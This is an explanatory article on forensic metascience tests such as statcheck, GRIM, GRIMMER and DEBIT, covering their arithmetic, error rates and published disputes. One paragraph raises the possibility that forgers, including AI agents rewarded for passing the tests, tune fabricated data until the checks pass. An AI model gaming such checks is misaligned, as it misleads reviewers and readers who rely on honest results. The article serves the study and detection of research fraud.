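# Forensic consistency tests for impossible or implausible reported statistics

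## What a consistency test is and what a failed one means

A consistency test checks whether the numbers in a scientific paper can all be true together, or are likely to occur together, given how the paper describes its data. Most of these tests need little beyond the paper itself. The checker takes the paper's summary statistics (such as means, standard deviations, percentages and test results), works out what each number implies about the others, and looks for a contradiction. This work is now called forensic metascience. Polytechnique Insights' *How to spot errors in medical research publications* quotes James Heathers, one of its leading practitioners, as saying that its purpose is "to modify trust" in research, not to "find fraud".

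Statistical work on invented numbers goes back at least to 1995, when Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman found that most people cannot produce random digits even when they try (The Embassy of Good Science, *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication*). Psychologists took up the subject in earnest after a run of scandals around 2012 (Crone and Green, 2025, *Tools of the data detective*). Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, had fabricated data for 55 of his publications, and three young researchers exposed him after seeing duplicated rows in his data files. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn then showed that published numbers could be enough to start an investigation. He noticed results that looked too good in papers by Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters, and used simulations to estimate how rarely honest sampling would produce them. Sanna left his university, and journals retracted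 five of his papers. Smeesters resigned and admitted leaving out data to reach significance. When a committee asked whether he had also invented data, he said the files had been lost with a home computer.

### One small data set

Suppose five people who slept well rate their mood from 1 to 7 and answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. Five people who slept badly answer 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores, which gives 22/5 = 4.4 for the good sleepers and 14/5 = 2.8 for the bad ones. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of scores, and take the square root. The squares add up to 5.2 for the good sleepers and 2.8 for the bad ones, so the SDs are √(5.2/4) = 1.14 and √(2.8/4) = 0.84.

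A test statistic sets the observed difference against the difference that chance alone would tend to produce. For two means the usual one is t:

t = (4.4 − 2.8) / √(1.3/5 + 0.7/5) = 1.6 / 0.632 = 2.53

The degrees of freedom are the number of scores free to vary once the group means are fixed. Each of the two groups has five scores and loses one, which leaves eight. The degrees of freedom determine how large t must be to count as surprising. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero, in either direction, if sleep made no difference to mood. Here it is .035, which is below the conventional .05 threshold for statistical significance.

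The paper would then report means of 4.4 and 2.8, SDs of 1.14 and 0.84, and "t(8) = 2.53, p = .035". These numbers constrain one another. The means, SDs and group sizes determine t, and t and the degrees of freedom determine p. The program statcheck recomputes p from t and the degrees of freedom. If the recomputed and printed p-values fall on opposite sides of the .05 threshold, the mistake is a decision error. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) distinguishes decision errors from ordinary inconsistencies because they change the conclusion.

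The sample size also limits which means are possible. The sum of five whole numbers is a whole number, so their mean must end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. The size of these steps is the granularity of the mean, and the GRIM test uses it to identify impossible means. For example, five whole-number ratings cannot average 4.5. A mean of 4.4 is possible, but not with an SD of 3.5 on this scale, because even the most widely spread ratings with that mean (1, 1, 6, 7 and 7) have an SD of only 3.13.

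### Rounding intervals

Authors round the numbers they report, so each printed number stands for a range of possible exact values, called its rounding interval. The interval extends half a unit of the last printed decimal place on either side of the number. For example, a mean printed as 4.4 could be anything from 4.35 up to, but not including, 4.45.

A checker who ignored rounding would often raise false alarms. If each mean and SD printed above could lie anywhere in its rounding interval, t could range from about 2.36 to 2.70, and any printed t in that range is consistent with the other values. Knowing more about the data narrows the range. If the ratings are whole numbers and each group has five members, the means must be exactly 4.4 and 2.8. Only the SDs are then uncertain, and t must lie between about 2.51 and 2.54.

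The width of the interval depends on how many decimal places the authors meant to report, which is not always clear. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives the example of a mean of 3.4 from 16 people. If the mean was rounded to one decimal place, the total of the scores lies between 53.6 and 55.2, so it could be 54 or 55. But some software drops trailing zeros, so 3.4 may stand for 3.40. The total would then lie between 54.32 and 54.48, and the mean would be impossible because that range contains no whole number.

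Then there is the matter of a final 5. Most people learn to round it up, while some programs round it to the nearest even digit, and the documentation of the error-checking package scrutiny, *Rounding in depth*, warns that the standard rounding function in the statistical language R cannot reproduce what other software does. This can decide a verdict. A trial of relaxation for cancer patients reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 on a whole-number scale, with 40 patients in each arm. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which conventional rounding turns into 5.68, and a total of 226 gives 5.65. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications* therefore counts 5.67 as a failure, though a borderline one, and 5.77 likewise. Under the default setting that roundwork's *Rounding options* recommends for consistency tests, both means would pass, because that setting accepts a final 5 rounded in either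 direction. The lenient rule is the better one for screening, since a checker rarely knows what software the authors used. (The journal did later retract the trial, after concerns about its data and p-values.)

### Impossible and implausible values

No data set of the described kind could produce a mean of 4.5 from five ratings, so the value is impossible. This conclusion is a matter of arithmetic, not probability, and requires no theory of mood or sleep and no assumptions about how people answer questionnaires. It applies only to the described sample size, scale and rounding, and if any of these is wrong, the conclusion is no longer supported.

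An implausible value is one that real data could produce but very rarely would. If the sleep researchers ran twelve groups of five and reported an SD of 1.14 for every one, the values would be arithmetically possible. But small samples from the same population differ in their spread as well as in their means, so twelve identical SDs would be extremely unlikely. To calculate how unlikely, the checker needs a model of how real data vary, including the shape of the distribution of scores, whether the groups are independent, and how similar studies turned out. Variance tests estimate the probability by simulating many studies under such a model. If the model is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and a result given a probability of one in ten thousand may not be unusual.

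Tests for implausible values can catch fabricators because people have poor intuitions about chance. *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication (WCRI 2015)* (2015) gives the example of someone inventing coin tosses, who will switch between heads and tails too often, a habit related to the gambler's fallacy.

Checklists used in practice separate impossible values from implausible ones. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 checks for people who review clinical trials. One is whether "the means and variances of integer data" are impossible. Others cover implausible baseline data and treatment effects.

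Both kinds of failure can appear in the same work. *Nutritional supplements and infection in the elderly* re-examined two reports that failed on arithmetic, because their means, SDs and significance levels were inconsistent with one another. The reports also failed on plausibility, because their SDs were less than a tenth of those in a set of comparison studies. One innocent explanation is that authors sometimes mislabel the standard error of the mean (the SD divided by the square root of the sample size) as an SD, which makes the spread look far too small. When the reanalysis allowed for this mistake, the numbers were still inconsistent and the SDs were still about three times too small.

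### What the checker needs to have

Crone and Green sort the tools by whether they require a study's raw data or only its summary statistics. The table uses their division and adds statcheck.

| Test | What the checker compares | Kind of failure | Material needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| statcheck | p-value with test statistic and degrees of freedom | Impossible | Printed paper |
| GRIM and GRIMMER | Mean and SD with sample size and scale | Impossible | Printed paper, small samples |
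| SPRITE | Mean and SD with data sets that would produce them | Mostly implausible | Printed paper |
| Variance tests | SDs with one another | Implausible | Printed paper and a simulation |
| Digit tests | Frequencies of digits with expected frequencies | Implausible | Many numbers, usually raw data |
| Correlation checks | Links between variables with those in similar studies | Implausible | Raw data from several studies |

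The boundary is not sharp. For example, researchers have also run digit tests on printed regression coefficients, though Anikin (2025) warns in *Can I trust this paper?* that the method produces many false alarms.

Having the data is better, when the authors will share them. Anikin reports that the journal editor T. Miyakawa asked for the data behind 41 manuscripts with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21 at once, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results, which left one. But a data file does not prove that anyone measured anything, since a person can invent a file as well as a table. Samsa (2024), in *Fabrication in a study about honesty*, had the raw data file of a paper under suspicion but no outside source to compare it with, and so had to judge the file by its internal consistency and plausibility, much as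 one judges a printed table. Settling the matter would take the raw logs, which are the original records of the study or computer run from which the authors calculated their numbers.

### What can lie behind a flag

A failed test is a flag. It calls for an explanation, and there are usually several candidates.

A reported mean of 4.5 for the five good sleepers would fail the test, but the number alone wouldn't show why. Somebody may have typed a 5 for a 4. One of the 4s may be missing because that person left the question blank or was excluded without mention. The remaining answers, 3, 4, 5 and 6, average exactly 4.5, so the mistake would be in the stated sample size. Each person's score may instead be the average of two mood questions. There would then be ten answers, possible means would be half as far apart, and 4.5 would be a valid mean that the checker had misjudged. Or someone may have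 made the number up without measuring anything.

Checkers make mistakes often enough to matter. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications* reports that commenters on PubPeer, a website for criticism of published papers, often treat age as a whole number of years, although researchers may calculate it in decimals from dates of birth. It also describes a dispute over Wisman and Shrira's experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic, Sakaluk, assumed that each participant had contributed one whole-number rating and found several means impossible using GRIM-style checks. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings. With the correct denominator, some of those means became possible. The article therefore recommends saying that a mean is inconsistent *if* the scores were whole numbers and the sample size is right.

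Honestly collected data can also fail tests for implausible values. For example, a nurse who rounds blood pressure readings to the nearest ten will produce very uneven final digits from real patients. The Embassy of Good Science therefore goes too far when it states that numbers are falsified if their final digits are not evenly distributed.

Many inconsistencies are stronger evidence of a problem than one, provided the checker has looked for innocent explanations. *Statistical heartburn* found about 150 in four articles from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab about diners at a buffet, after generous allowances for rounding and repeated attempts to work out the correct sample sizes. A stray typing error cannot account for that many, and it is reasonable to stop relying on the articles' conclusions. The inconsistencies do not establish whether the cause was chaotic record-keeping or something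 worse. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly say that their checklist for clinical trials is not a diagnostic test for fraud, because a reviewer generally cannot rule out honest error.

### Sensitivity and false positive rate

Anyone screening papers with a consistency test needs to know its sensitivity, which is the share of fabricated papers it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of genuine papers it flags.

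Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged paper is fabricated, because that also depends on how common fabrication is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers are fabricated, and a test has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. The test flags 10 of the fabricated papers and 49 of the 980 genuine ones, so only about one flagged paper in six is fabricated. If the sensitivity were 100%, 20 of the 69 flagged papers would be fabricated. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% instead would raise the share to about half.

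A 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) gives real counts for the simpler task of finding inconsistent results. By its count, statcheck correctly flagged 29 inconsistent results among 1,120 test results, missed an estimated 27, and wrongly flagged 19 consistent ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 52% and its false positive rate just under 2%, but only 60% of its flags were correct.

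These figures do not apply to detecting fabrication. A test that catches a typing error in an honest paper has correctly identified an error, but the result is a false positive if the aim is to find fabricated papers. Even a test with flawless arithmetic can therefore have a high false positive rate where honest mistakes are common. Error rates for detecting fabrication are also hard to measure because nobody has a reliable list of fabricated papers. Wilkinson and colleagues caution against using retractions as the standard because decisions to retract are subjective and somewhat arbitrary.

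Both rates are uncertain for papers written by AI, because the tests were developed around people who made up numbers in their heads. Anikin notes that data generated by a computer from realistic distributions will show no obvious anomalies in their digits, although the groups may match too well or the usual correlations may be missing. Crone and Green add that a determined fabricator could run the tests privately and adjust the data until they pass, and Wilkinson and colleagues leave open whether forgers using language models could get around their checklist. It is therefore unclear how well consistency tests can screen AI-written papers when no raw logs exist to check them against, or what happens when an AI agent is rewarded for passing the tests.

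## Recomputing p-values with statcheck

The sleep study above reported "t(8) = 2.53, p = .035". Anyone with a table of the t distribution can check that the p-value follows from the other two numbers, but checking every result in a journal by hand is slow and prone to mistakes. In November 2014, Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, two researchers in the Netherlands, released statcheck, a free R package that automates the check. They call it a "spellchecker" for statistics. It finds reporting errors but cannot judge whether the study was any good.

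### How the program reaches a verdict

Nuijten and Polanin (2020) divide the statcheck procedure into four steps. The program converts an article from PDF or HTML to plain text, searches the text for statistical results, recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, and compares it with the printed one.

The search uses regular expressions, which are templates for strings of characters. The template for a t-test matches results in the layout that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001". It consists of the letter t, a number in round brackets, an equals or inequality sign, another number, a comma, the letter p, a sign and a final number. Statcheck has similar templates for F (which compares several means at once), r (a correlation), χ² (which compares counts), Z, and Q (which measures how much the studies in a meta-analysis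 disagree).

Recomputing p from t works as it did for the sleep study. A correlation must first be converted to t using t = r√df / √(1 − r²). For example, r(12) = .34 gives a t of 1.25 and a p-value of .23.

The comparison has to allow for rounding. If a paper reports t(85) = 2.86, p = .005, the unrounded t could be anywhere from 2.855 to 2.865. With 85 degrees of freedom, those limits give p-values of about .0054 and .0053. Both round to .005, so the result is consistent.

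Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 2.00, p = .04. A t of exactly 2 gives a p-value of about .055, and t values from 1.995 to 2.005 give p-values between .0547 and .0559. None of these rounds to .04, so statcheck labels the result an error. It is also a decision error, because the reported p-value is below .05 and every possible recomputed value is above it.

Statcheck is more lenient when results are reported to fewer decimals. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, give the example t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t reported as 2.0 could be as large as 2.05, which has a p-value of .0498, so the program accepts the result. It also accepts an example from the statcheck manual, t(99) = 1.95, p = .05, because the recomputed p-value is .054, which rounds to .05. The reported numbers are consistent, though a reader may well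 object if a paper calls that result significant.

Two default settings affect the labels. The program treats "p = .05" as a claim of significance, because Nuijten and her colleagues checked 236 such cases and found that the papers' authors had interpreted 94.3% of them as significant. It treats "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value cannot be zero.

A one-tailed test counts only differences in the direction that the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value if the difference goes that way. Suppose a paper reports t(48) = 1.82, p < .05. The two-tailed p-value is .075, which would make the reported result a decision error, but the one-tailed p-value is .037. If the user switches on the option for one-tailed tests, statcheck searches the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", and if it finds any of them, it accepts results that would be correct as one-tailed tests. The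 words can appear anywhere, so a one-tailed test on page 3 can lead statcheck to accept a real error on page 10. The option also fails when a difference goes against the prediction. The correct one-tailed p-value is then one minus half the two-tailed value, and statcheck wrongly flags it.

A flag means that the reported numbers are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. If a researcher types F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001 instead of 12.03, statcheck reports a decision error even though the p-value is right. The manual lists other ordinary causes, such as swapped digits (.25 for .52), a sample size entered in place of the degrees of freedom, and an earlier result pasted in as a template and only partly updated.

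### The survey of psychology journals

Nuijten and colleagues' survey of eight psychology journals, published online in 2015 and in print in 2016, was the first large use of statcheck. They collected 30,717 articles published between 1985 and 2013, and statcheck extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 of them. Of these, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were decision errors, which they called "gross inconsistencies".

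The rates per paper are much higher because the median paper had 11 readable results, any of which could be inconsistent. Of the papers with results, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had at least one decision error. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had one of the lowest rates of inconsistency per p-value (9.0%) but the largest share of papers with at least one inconsistency (57.6%), because its papers report so many tests.

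These figures are historical, and the error rates were stable or falling even within the period they cover. Meta-analyses had similar problems. Nuijten and Polanin ran statcheck on 402 of them and found readable results in 87. Of those 87, 39.1% contained an inconsistency and 8% contained a decision error.

Most of the inconsistencies look accidental, since an author gains nothing by printing .37 instead of .38. Schmidt describes a reanalysis of the survey data by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who found that most of the deviations were small. Lakens attributed them largely to copying errors, authors writing "<" where they meant "=", p-values reported as .000, and statcheck's failures to recognise a test.

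The decision errors are more worrying, because they favour significance. The survey found them in 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. Recomputing every p-value lowered the share of significant results from 76.6% to 74.4%. Some authors may have rounded down on purpose, and others may not have double-checked a result they hoped for. Journals may also have been more willing to publish errors that produced significance. The printed numbers are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

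These figures suggest that statcheck would be a poor detector of fabrication. Nearly all of the surveyed papers are presumably genuine, so flagging every paper with an inconsistency would give a false positive rate of about 50%. Flagging only decision errors would still wrongly flag about 13% of genuine papers. Statcheck can also easily miss fabricated data, because analysing an invented data file with ordinary software produces a t, degrees of freedom and p-value that agree perfectly.

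### Corrected p-values

Statcheck flags some results that are correct. The Bonferroni correction guards against chance findings across many tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Some researchers instead multiply the p-value by that number, which leads to the same decision. With three tests, a p-value of .01 is then reported as .03 next to a t statistic that still implies .01, so statcheck marks the result as an error.

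Another kind of correction applies when researchers measure the same people several times. The usual F-test then assumes that the differences between two measurements have the same variance for every pair, a condition called sphericity. If the data violate it, the Greenhouse–Geisser and Huynh–Feldt corrections multiply the degrees of freedom by a number between zero and one, which raises the p-value. According to Schmidt, authors usually print the original degrees of freedom next to the corrected p-value, because fractional degrees of freedom confuse readers.

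In 2016, statcheck's developers were scanning thousands of psychology papers and posting automatic reports on PubPeer, including reports on two of Schmidt's papers. One report listed F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053 as a decision error because the recomputed p-value was .038. The paper had applied a statistical correction that raised the p-value and led to the more cautious conclusion. Schmidt accepted only four of the 18 flags in that paper as real mistakes, and one of the 17 in the other.

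He adds that the program can reward the wrong behaviour, because authors who should correct their p-values but don't will print numbers that match and get a clean report. This is a fair criticism of treating a clean report as proof of quality. It is a weaker objection to the program's flags, because the flagged numbers do disagree.

In October 2016, the German Psychological Society (DGP) argued that a public flag damages a paper's reputation even when the flag is false, and that anyone who posts a false flag should remove it at once. The statcheck team replied the same year that authors were free to comment under the reports, and that its publications had clearly described the program's shortcomings.

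The two sides also disagreed about how often corrections cause trouble. The survey found the word "Bonferroni" in only 0.3% of its articles and concluded that corrections would hardly affect its results. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of about 800 papers on his own computer. His collection was not a representative sample, but he was right that the survey's estimate was too low. The developers acknowledged this in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), by Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues.

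That study also examined articles that used any of five types of statistical correction and linked 97 of their 798 inconsistencies (12.2%) to the correction. The share was 9.2% for Bonferroni and 33.3% for Greenhouse–Geisser. Corrections therefore cannot explain most of the errors in the psychology literature, but they can explain most of the flags in a single paper that relies on repeated measurements, as they did in Schmidt's.

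To keep corrected results consistent, Nuijten and Polanin advise authors to divide the significance threshold instead of multiplying the p-value, and to report corrected degrees of freedom with a corrected p-value.

### Results the program never reads

Statcheck misses results that depart from its fixed template. In an early comparison, Nuijten and colleagues found that it had read 67.5% of the results that researchers had extracted by hand. Most of the missed results fell into two groups. In 201 cases, another number appeared between the test statistic and the p-value, as in "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02". Another 150 results were in tables, where the degrees of freedom often appear in the caption, far from their p-values.

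Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings. It did not recognise a result with a semicolon in place of the comma, with square brackets in place of round ones, or with two spaces after the comma. It also missed "t(1,234) = 5.6, p < .05" because of the comma in the thousands. The program misses more results in PDF files, since some publishers insert mathematical signs as images, which disappear when it converts the file to text.

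The program also made the opposite mistake. Its template for χ² accepted almost any letter in place of the Greek one, so it read "R2(12) = .3, p < .05", which describes how well a model fits, as a χ² test and reported a decision error. Böschen wrote a competing extraction tool, and arbitrary strings cannot show how often such cases occur in real papers. But anyone can repeat the tests, and they show that a typing error in the layout of a result, as opposed to its numbers, will usually stop statcheck from checking the result at all.

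Statcheck gives no warning when it fails to read a result, so a clean report can mean that all the numbers agree or that the program read only a few of them. As a rough guide, one column of the R version's output gives the share of all the p-values it found that belonged to a complete APA-style result. If that share is low, the user should check the rest by hand.

### Two denominators

The published figures for statcheck's performance seem to conflict, although they come from the same validity study. The statcheck website gives an accuracy of between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on the settings. Schmidt gives a sensitivity of 52%, which Böschen repeats.

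The study used 1,120 results that other researchers had already checked by hand, drawn from 48 psychology articles. Statcheck extracted 685 of them, or 61.2%. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) reprints the detailed counts. With the one-tailed option on, statcheck flagged 29 of the 34 extracted results that were truly inconsistent and passed 632 of the 651 that were consistent. Its sensitivity was 29/34, or 85.3%, and its accuracy was (29 + 632)/685, or 96.5%.

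Schmidt's calculation includes the 435 results that statcheck never extracted. Nobody had counted the inconsistencies among them for this purpose, but if they were as common as in the extracted results (about 5%), there would be another 22. The total would then be 56 inconsistent results, of which statcheck found 29.

| | Developers | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Results considered | 685 extracted | 1,120 in the articles |
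| Inconsistent results | 34 | 56, partly estimated |
| Correctly flagged | 29 | 29 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 51.8% |

The two figures are compatible. If statcheck reads 61% of the results and detects 85% of the inconsistencies in them, it detects about 52% of all inconsistencies.

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures because most results are consistent. A program that never flagged anything would have classified 651 of the 685 extracted results correctly, an accuracy of 95%.

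The share of correct flags, 60% by Schmidt's count, depends on the definition of an error. Of the 19 false alarms, seven were p-values printed as .000 and 11 were Huynh–Feldt results with uncorrected degrees of freedom. The developers tried a stricter definition that counts both as reporting errors, and under it only one of 48 flags was false. Their paper originally gave this number as 5, which they corrected after Pleunes noticed the mistake while recalculating their percentages. Statcheck did best on decision errors; with the one-tailed option on, all seven flags were right and it missed one case.

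An author whose paper is flagged should therefore take the flag seriously, especially if it concerns a decision error. For someone who screens papers, Schmidt's denominator is the right one, because an inconsistent result does the same harm whether or not statcheck can read it. His 52% may be too high for fields outside psychology, where fewer journals use APA style. In the large survey, statcheck found readable results in 85.1% of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* but in only 24.1% of the psychology articles from the general science publisher PLOS, although some of the PLOS articles may have contained no significance tests.

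The validity study used version 1.2.2, from August 2016, and Böschen tested version 1.4.0, from 2023. The current version, 1.6.1, came out on 26 October 2026 and was the first release since February 2024. *Extract Statistics from Articles and Recompute P-Values* (Nuijten and Epskamp, 2026) still describes a program that uses regular expressions to search for APA-style results, so statcheck remains limited to that style, though language models can now extract results in other formats.

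### Journals that check before publication

An inconsistency is easiest to correct before the paper is published. Since the beginning of 2017, the publisher PsychOpen has run statcheck on all the research articles it accepts. Two leading journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, made it part of peer review.

Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts compared these two journals with two matched journals that had not adopted statcheck, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024). Their preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and more than 147,000 statistics from before and after the program's introduction. Inconsistencies and decision errors both declined "considerably" more steeply in the journals that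 used statcheck.

The comparison journals make this better evidence than a simple before-and-after study, because if psychologists in general had become more careful, errors should have fallen at a similar rate in all four journals. But the study is a quasi-experiment, since journals were not randomly assigned to adopt the program. Editors who choose to check statistics may introduce other reforms too, and *Psychological Science* was already awarding badges to papers with open data by 2015. It also had the lowest share of papers with decision errors among the eight journals in the earlier survey, at 6.5% of papers with results, while the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest, at 15.8%. The researchers claim only "preliminary support" for the program's usefulness.

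Using statcheck to measure its own effect raises another problem. Böschen objects that many results may pass because the program does not recognise them, so part of a decline in flagged errors could come from changes in how authors write their results. An author can also remove a flag without correcting the mistake. If the t-value is wrong and the p-value is right, changing the p-value to match removes the flag but leaves the paper with two wrong numbers instead of one. The website advises authors to return to their statistical software and find out which number is wrong, but a reader of the finished paper cannot tell whether they did.

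## Testing whether means and standard deviations are possible with GRIM and GRIMMER

Statcheck starts from the reported test statistic, so it passes any t that matches its p-value, even if no group of people could have produced the means behind it. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) shows how to check the means. It opens with an invented experiment in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and 27 drink water, and all then rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The Kool-Aid group averages 5.19 (SD 1.34) and the water group 3.87 (SD 1.41), with t(53) = 3.56, p < .001. The t follows from the means and SDs, and the p-value follows from the t, but both means are impossible.

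### Why a mean moves in steps

Like the mood ratings in the sleep study, the 28 ratings add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/28, or about 0.036. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32. The nearest possible totals, 145 and 146, give means that round to 5.18 and 5.21, so no total gives 5.19. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

For a mean M printed to D decimal places, the exact mean lies between M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ and M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ. The checker multiplies both limits of this rounding interval by the group size n and looks for a whole number between the results. For a mean of 5.19 and 28 people, the results are 145.18 and 145.46, so the mean fails because no whole number lies between them.

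If one of the 28 students had skipped the question, the limits would be 139.995 and 140.265. The total could then be 140, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. The test result is therefore reliable only if the stated group size is correct. Swapping the two group sizes would still not make all the reported means possible, because a mean of 3.87 is impossible with either 27 or 28 people.

Many questionnaires average several questions into one score. With three questions, each person's score is a multiple of 1/3, and the mean of n people is a multiple of 1/(3n). For a scale of L questions (usually called items), the checker uses nL in place of n. In Brown and Heathers' example, 21 people rate how rich, famous and successful they feel, and the reported mean is 3.77. The 63 answers add up to a whole number, but 237/63 rounds to 3.76 and 238/63 to 3.78, so the mean is impossible. If the paper reports the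 sum of the three answers instead of their average, each person's score is a whole number and n needs no adjustment.

GRIM also works on percentages, and it can be used with larger groups because a percentage printed to one decimal place is a fraction printed to three. For example, a paper might report that 29.1% (.291) of 847 people agreed with a statement. That is impossible, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%. A machine-learning model's accuracy on a test of known length has the same kind of granularity.

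### How many wrong means GRIM catches

A mean printed to two decimals can end in any of 100 ways, from .00 to .99. A group of 28 can produce only 28 of these endings, so GRIM would reject 72% of means with random decimals. scrutiny's *GRIM*, part of the documentation of the R package, gives the general formula for the share it rejects:

share rejected = 1 − nL/10ᴰ

When n people each answer L questions and their mean is reported to D decimals, GRIM cannot reject any mean if nL is at least 10ᴰ. With two decimals, GRIM rejects 90% of random means from 10 people who answer one question, and 37% of those from 21 people who answer three. It cannot reject any from 25 people who answer five, because 25 × 5 is more than 100.

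GRIM is more likely to catch at least one error when a paper contains several wrong means. With 75 people, a single mistyped mean has a 75% chance of passing GRIM, but Brown and Heathers calculate that six mistyped means would all pass only 17.8% of the time.

Real errors are not random, however. *Statistical heartburn* gives the example of a true mean of 4.28 from 58 people. GRIM catches the error if the author prints 4.27 but not 4.26, which another total of the 58 answers would produce. And as with statcheck, a forger can escape GRIM by inventing a whole column of answers and letting software do the arithmetic. The formula estimates the test's sensitivity only for means that people invent directly, choosing the decimals without thinking about n.

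Lenient rounding also weakens the test at certain group sizes. With 80 people, every fourth total gives a mean that ends in a 5 in the third decimal place. If the checker accepts these means rounded either up or down, GRIM cannot reject any two-decimal mean, although the formula gives a rejection rate of 20%. With 40 people, the share rejected falls from 60% to 40%.

### Checking the standard deviation too

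SDs of whole-number data are also granular, but the steps are harder to see. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, found these steps by having a computer list the variances (squared SDs) of every combination of small whole numbers. For each group size of five or more, the fractional parts of the variances repeated in a fixed pattern, and each variance occurred only with certain means. The search could take almost a day for the larger groups, and Anaya could not prove that the lists were complete.

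In 2018, Aurélien Allard replaced the lists with a few lines of algebra. Let S be the sum of the answers and Q the sum of their squares. The usual formula for the SD can be written as

SD² = (Q − S²/n) / (n − 1)

and rearranging it gives

Q = (n − 1) × SD² + S²/n

The paper reports n and the SD, and the GRIM calculation gives S, the sum of the scores. The checker can use these to calculate Q, the sum of the squared scores, which must be a whole number because each score is a whole number.

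Q must also have the same parity as S (both odd or both even). Squaring a whole number doesn't change its parity, so squaring every answer doesn't change the parity of the total.

Suppose ten people have a mean of 3.50. Then S is 35 and S²/n is 122.5. The table shows the results for three SDs, after allowing for rounding.

| Printed SD | Range for Q | Whole number in the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
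| 1.08 | 132.90 to 133.10 | 133, odd like 35 | Possible |
| 1.10 | 133.29 to 133.49 | None | Impossible |
| 1.13 | 133.89 to 134.09 | 134, but even | Impossible |

The answers 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 have a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 1.08. Their sum of squares, Q, is 133. The neighbouring odd values of Q, 131 and 135, give SDs of 0.97 and 1.18, so 1.08 is the only SD between those two that is possible with this mean.

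The same algebra gives the test's power. When a paper prints the SD to two decimals, the range for Q is about 0.02 × (n − 1) × SD wide, and the allowed values of Q are 2 apart. The chance that a random SD passes is therefore about (n − 1) × SD/100. That is 10% for ten people and an SD of 1.1, but almost 75% for 50 people and an SD of 1.5. This fits Anaya's observation that GRIMMER is strongest when both the group and the SD are small.

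Allard checked the method on 100,000 simulated samples of whole numbers, and all of them passed. He then tried about 11 million combinations of a mean from 1 to 7, an SD from 0 to 4 and a group size from 5 to 50. GRIM rejected 76% of them, and GRIMMER rejected another 12%, about half of those that had passed GRIM.

Neither test considers the limits of the scale. Ten people who average 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 7 must all have answered 1, so their SD must be zero. But GRIMMER accepts an SD of 1.05, because five answers of 0 and five of 2 would produce it. The checker must rule out such cases separately. scrutiny's *GRIMMER*, the manual for one release of the package, also advises users to avoid the setting for scales with several items because the setting contains a bug.

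### Yes-or-no data

Many papers code a yes-or-no variable as 1 and 0 and then print its mean and SD. Since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, Q equals S, and the formula for the SD becomes

SD = √(M × (1 − M) × n/(n − 1))

For binary data, the mean and the group size completely determine the SD. Heathers and Brown turned this into a test called DEBIT, short for "descriptive binary test". Unlike GRIM, it works for large samples. One example in scrutiny's *DEBIT* has 1,683 people, a mean of 0.19 and an SD of 0.35. A mean of 0.19 requires an SD of 0.39 or 0.40, so the numbers are inconsistent. A mean of 0.14 would fit, so the error could be a single mistyped digit.

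DEBIT is weak when the mean is near 0.50. In a large sample, every mean from 0.43 to 0.57 gives an SD of 0.50, so the test would miss a mean of 0.45 misprinted as 0.54.

### The study of 260 articles

Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on articles published in three leading psychology journals between 2011 and 2015. They searched for the word "Likert", the usual name for rating scales like the one in the pig experiment, and took up to 100 articles from each journal, or 260 in all. They set aside 189, mainly because they had no suitable data or the groups were too large. Of the remaining 71, 36 had at least one impossible mean or percentage. Brown and Heathers rated the problems as minor in 15 articles, moderate in five and substantial in 16, which had more impossible values.

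The 36 articles with impossible means are 51% of those that GRIM could test but only 14% of the sample. Nobody knows how many of the 189 untestable articles had similar errors, so we can't conclude that half of all psychology articles contain impossible means. The true share among the testable articles may be higher than 51%, because an article counted as clean if the few means that GRIM could check were possible.

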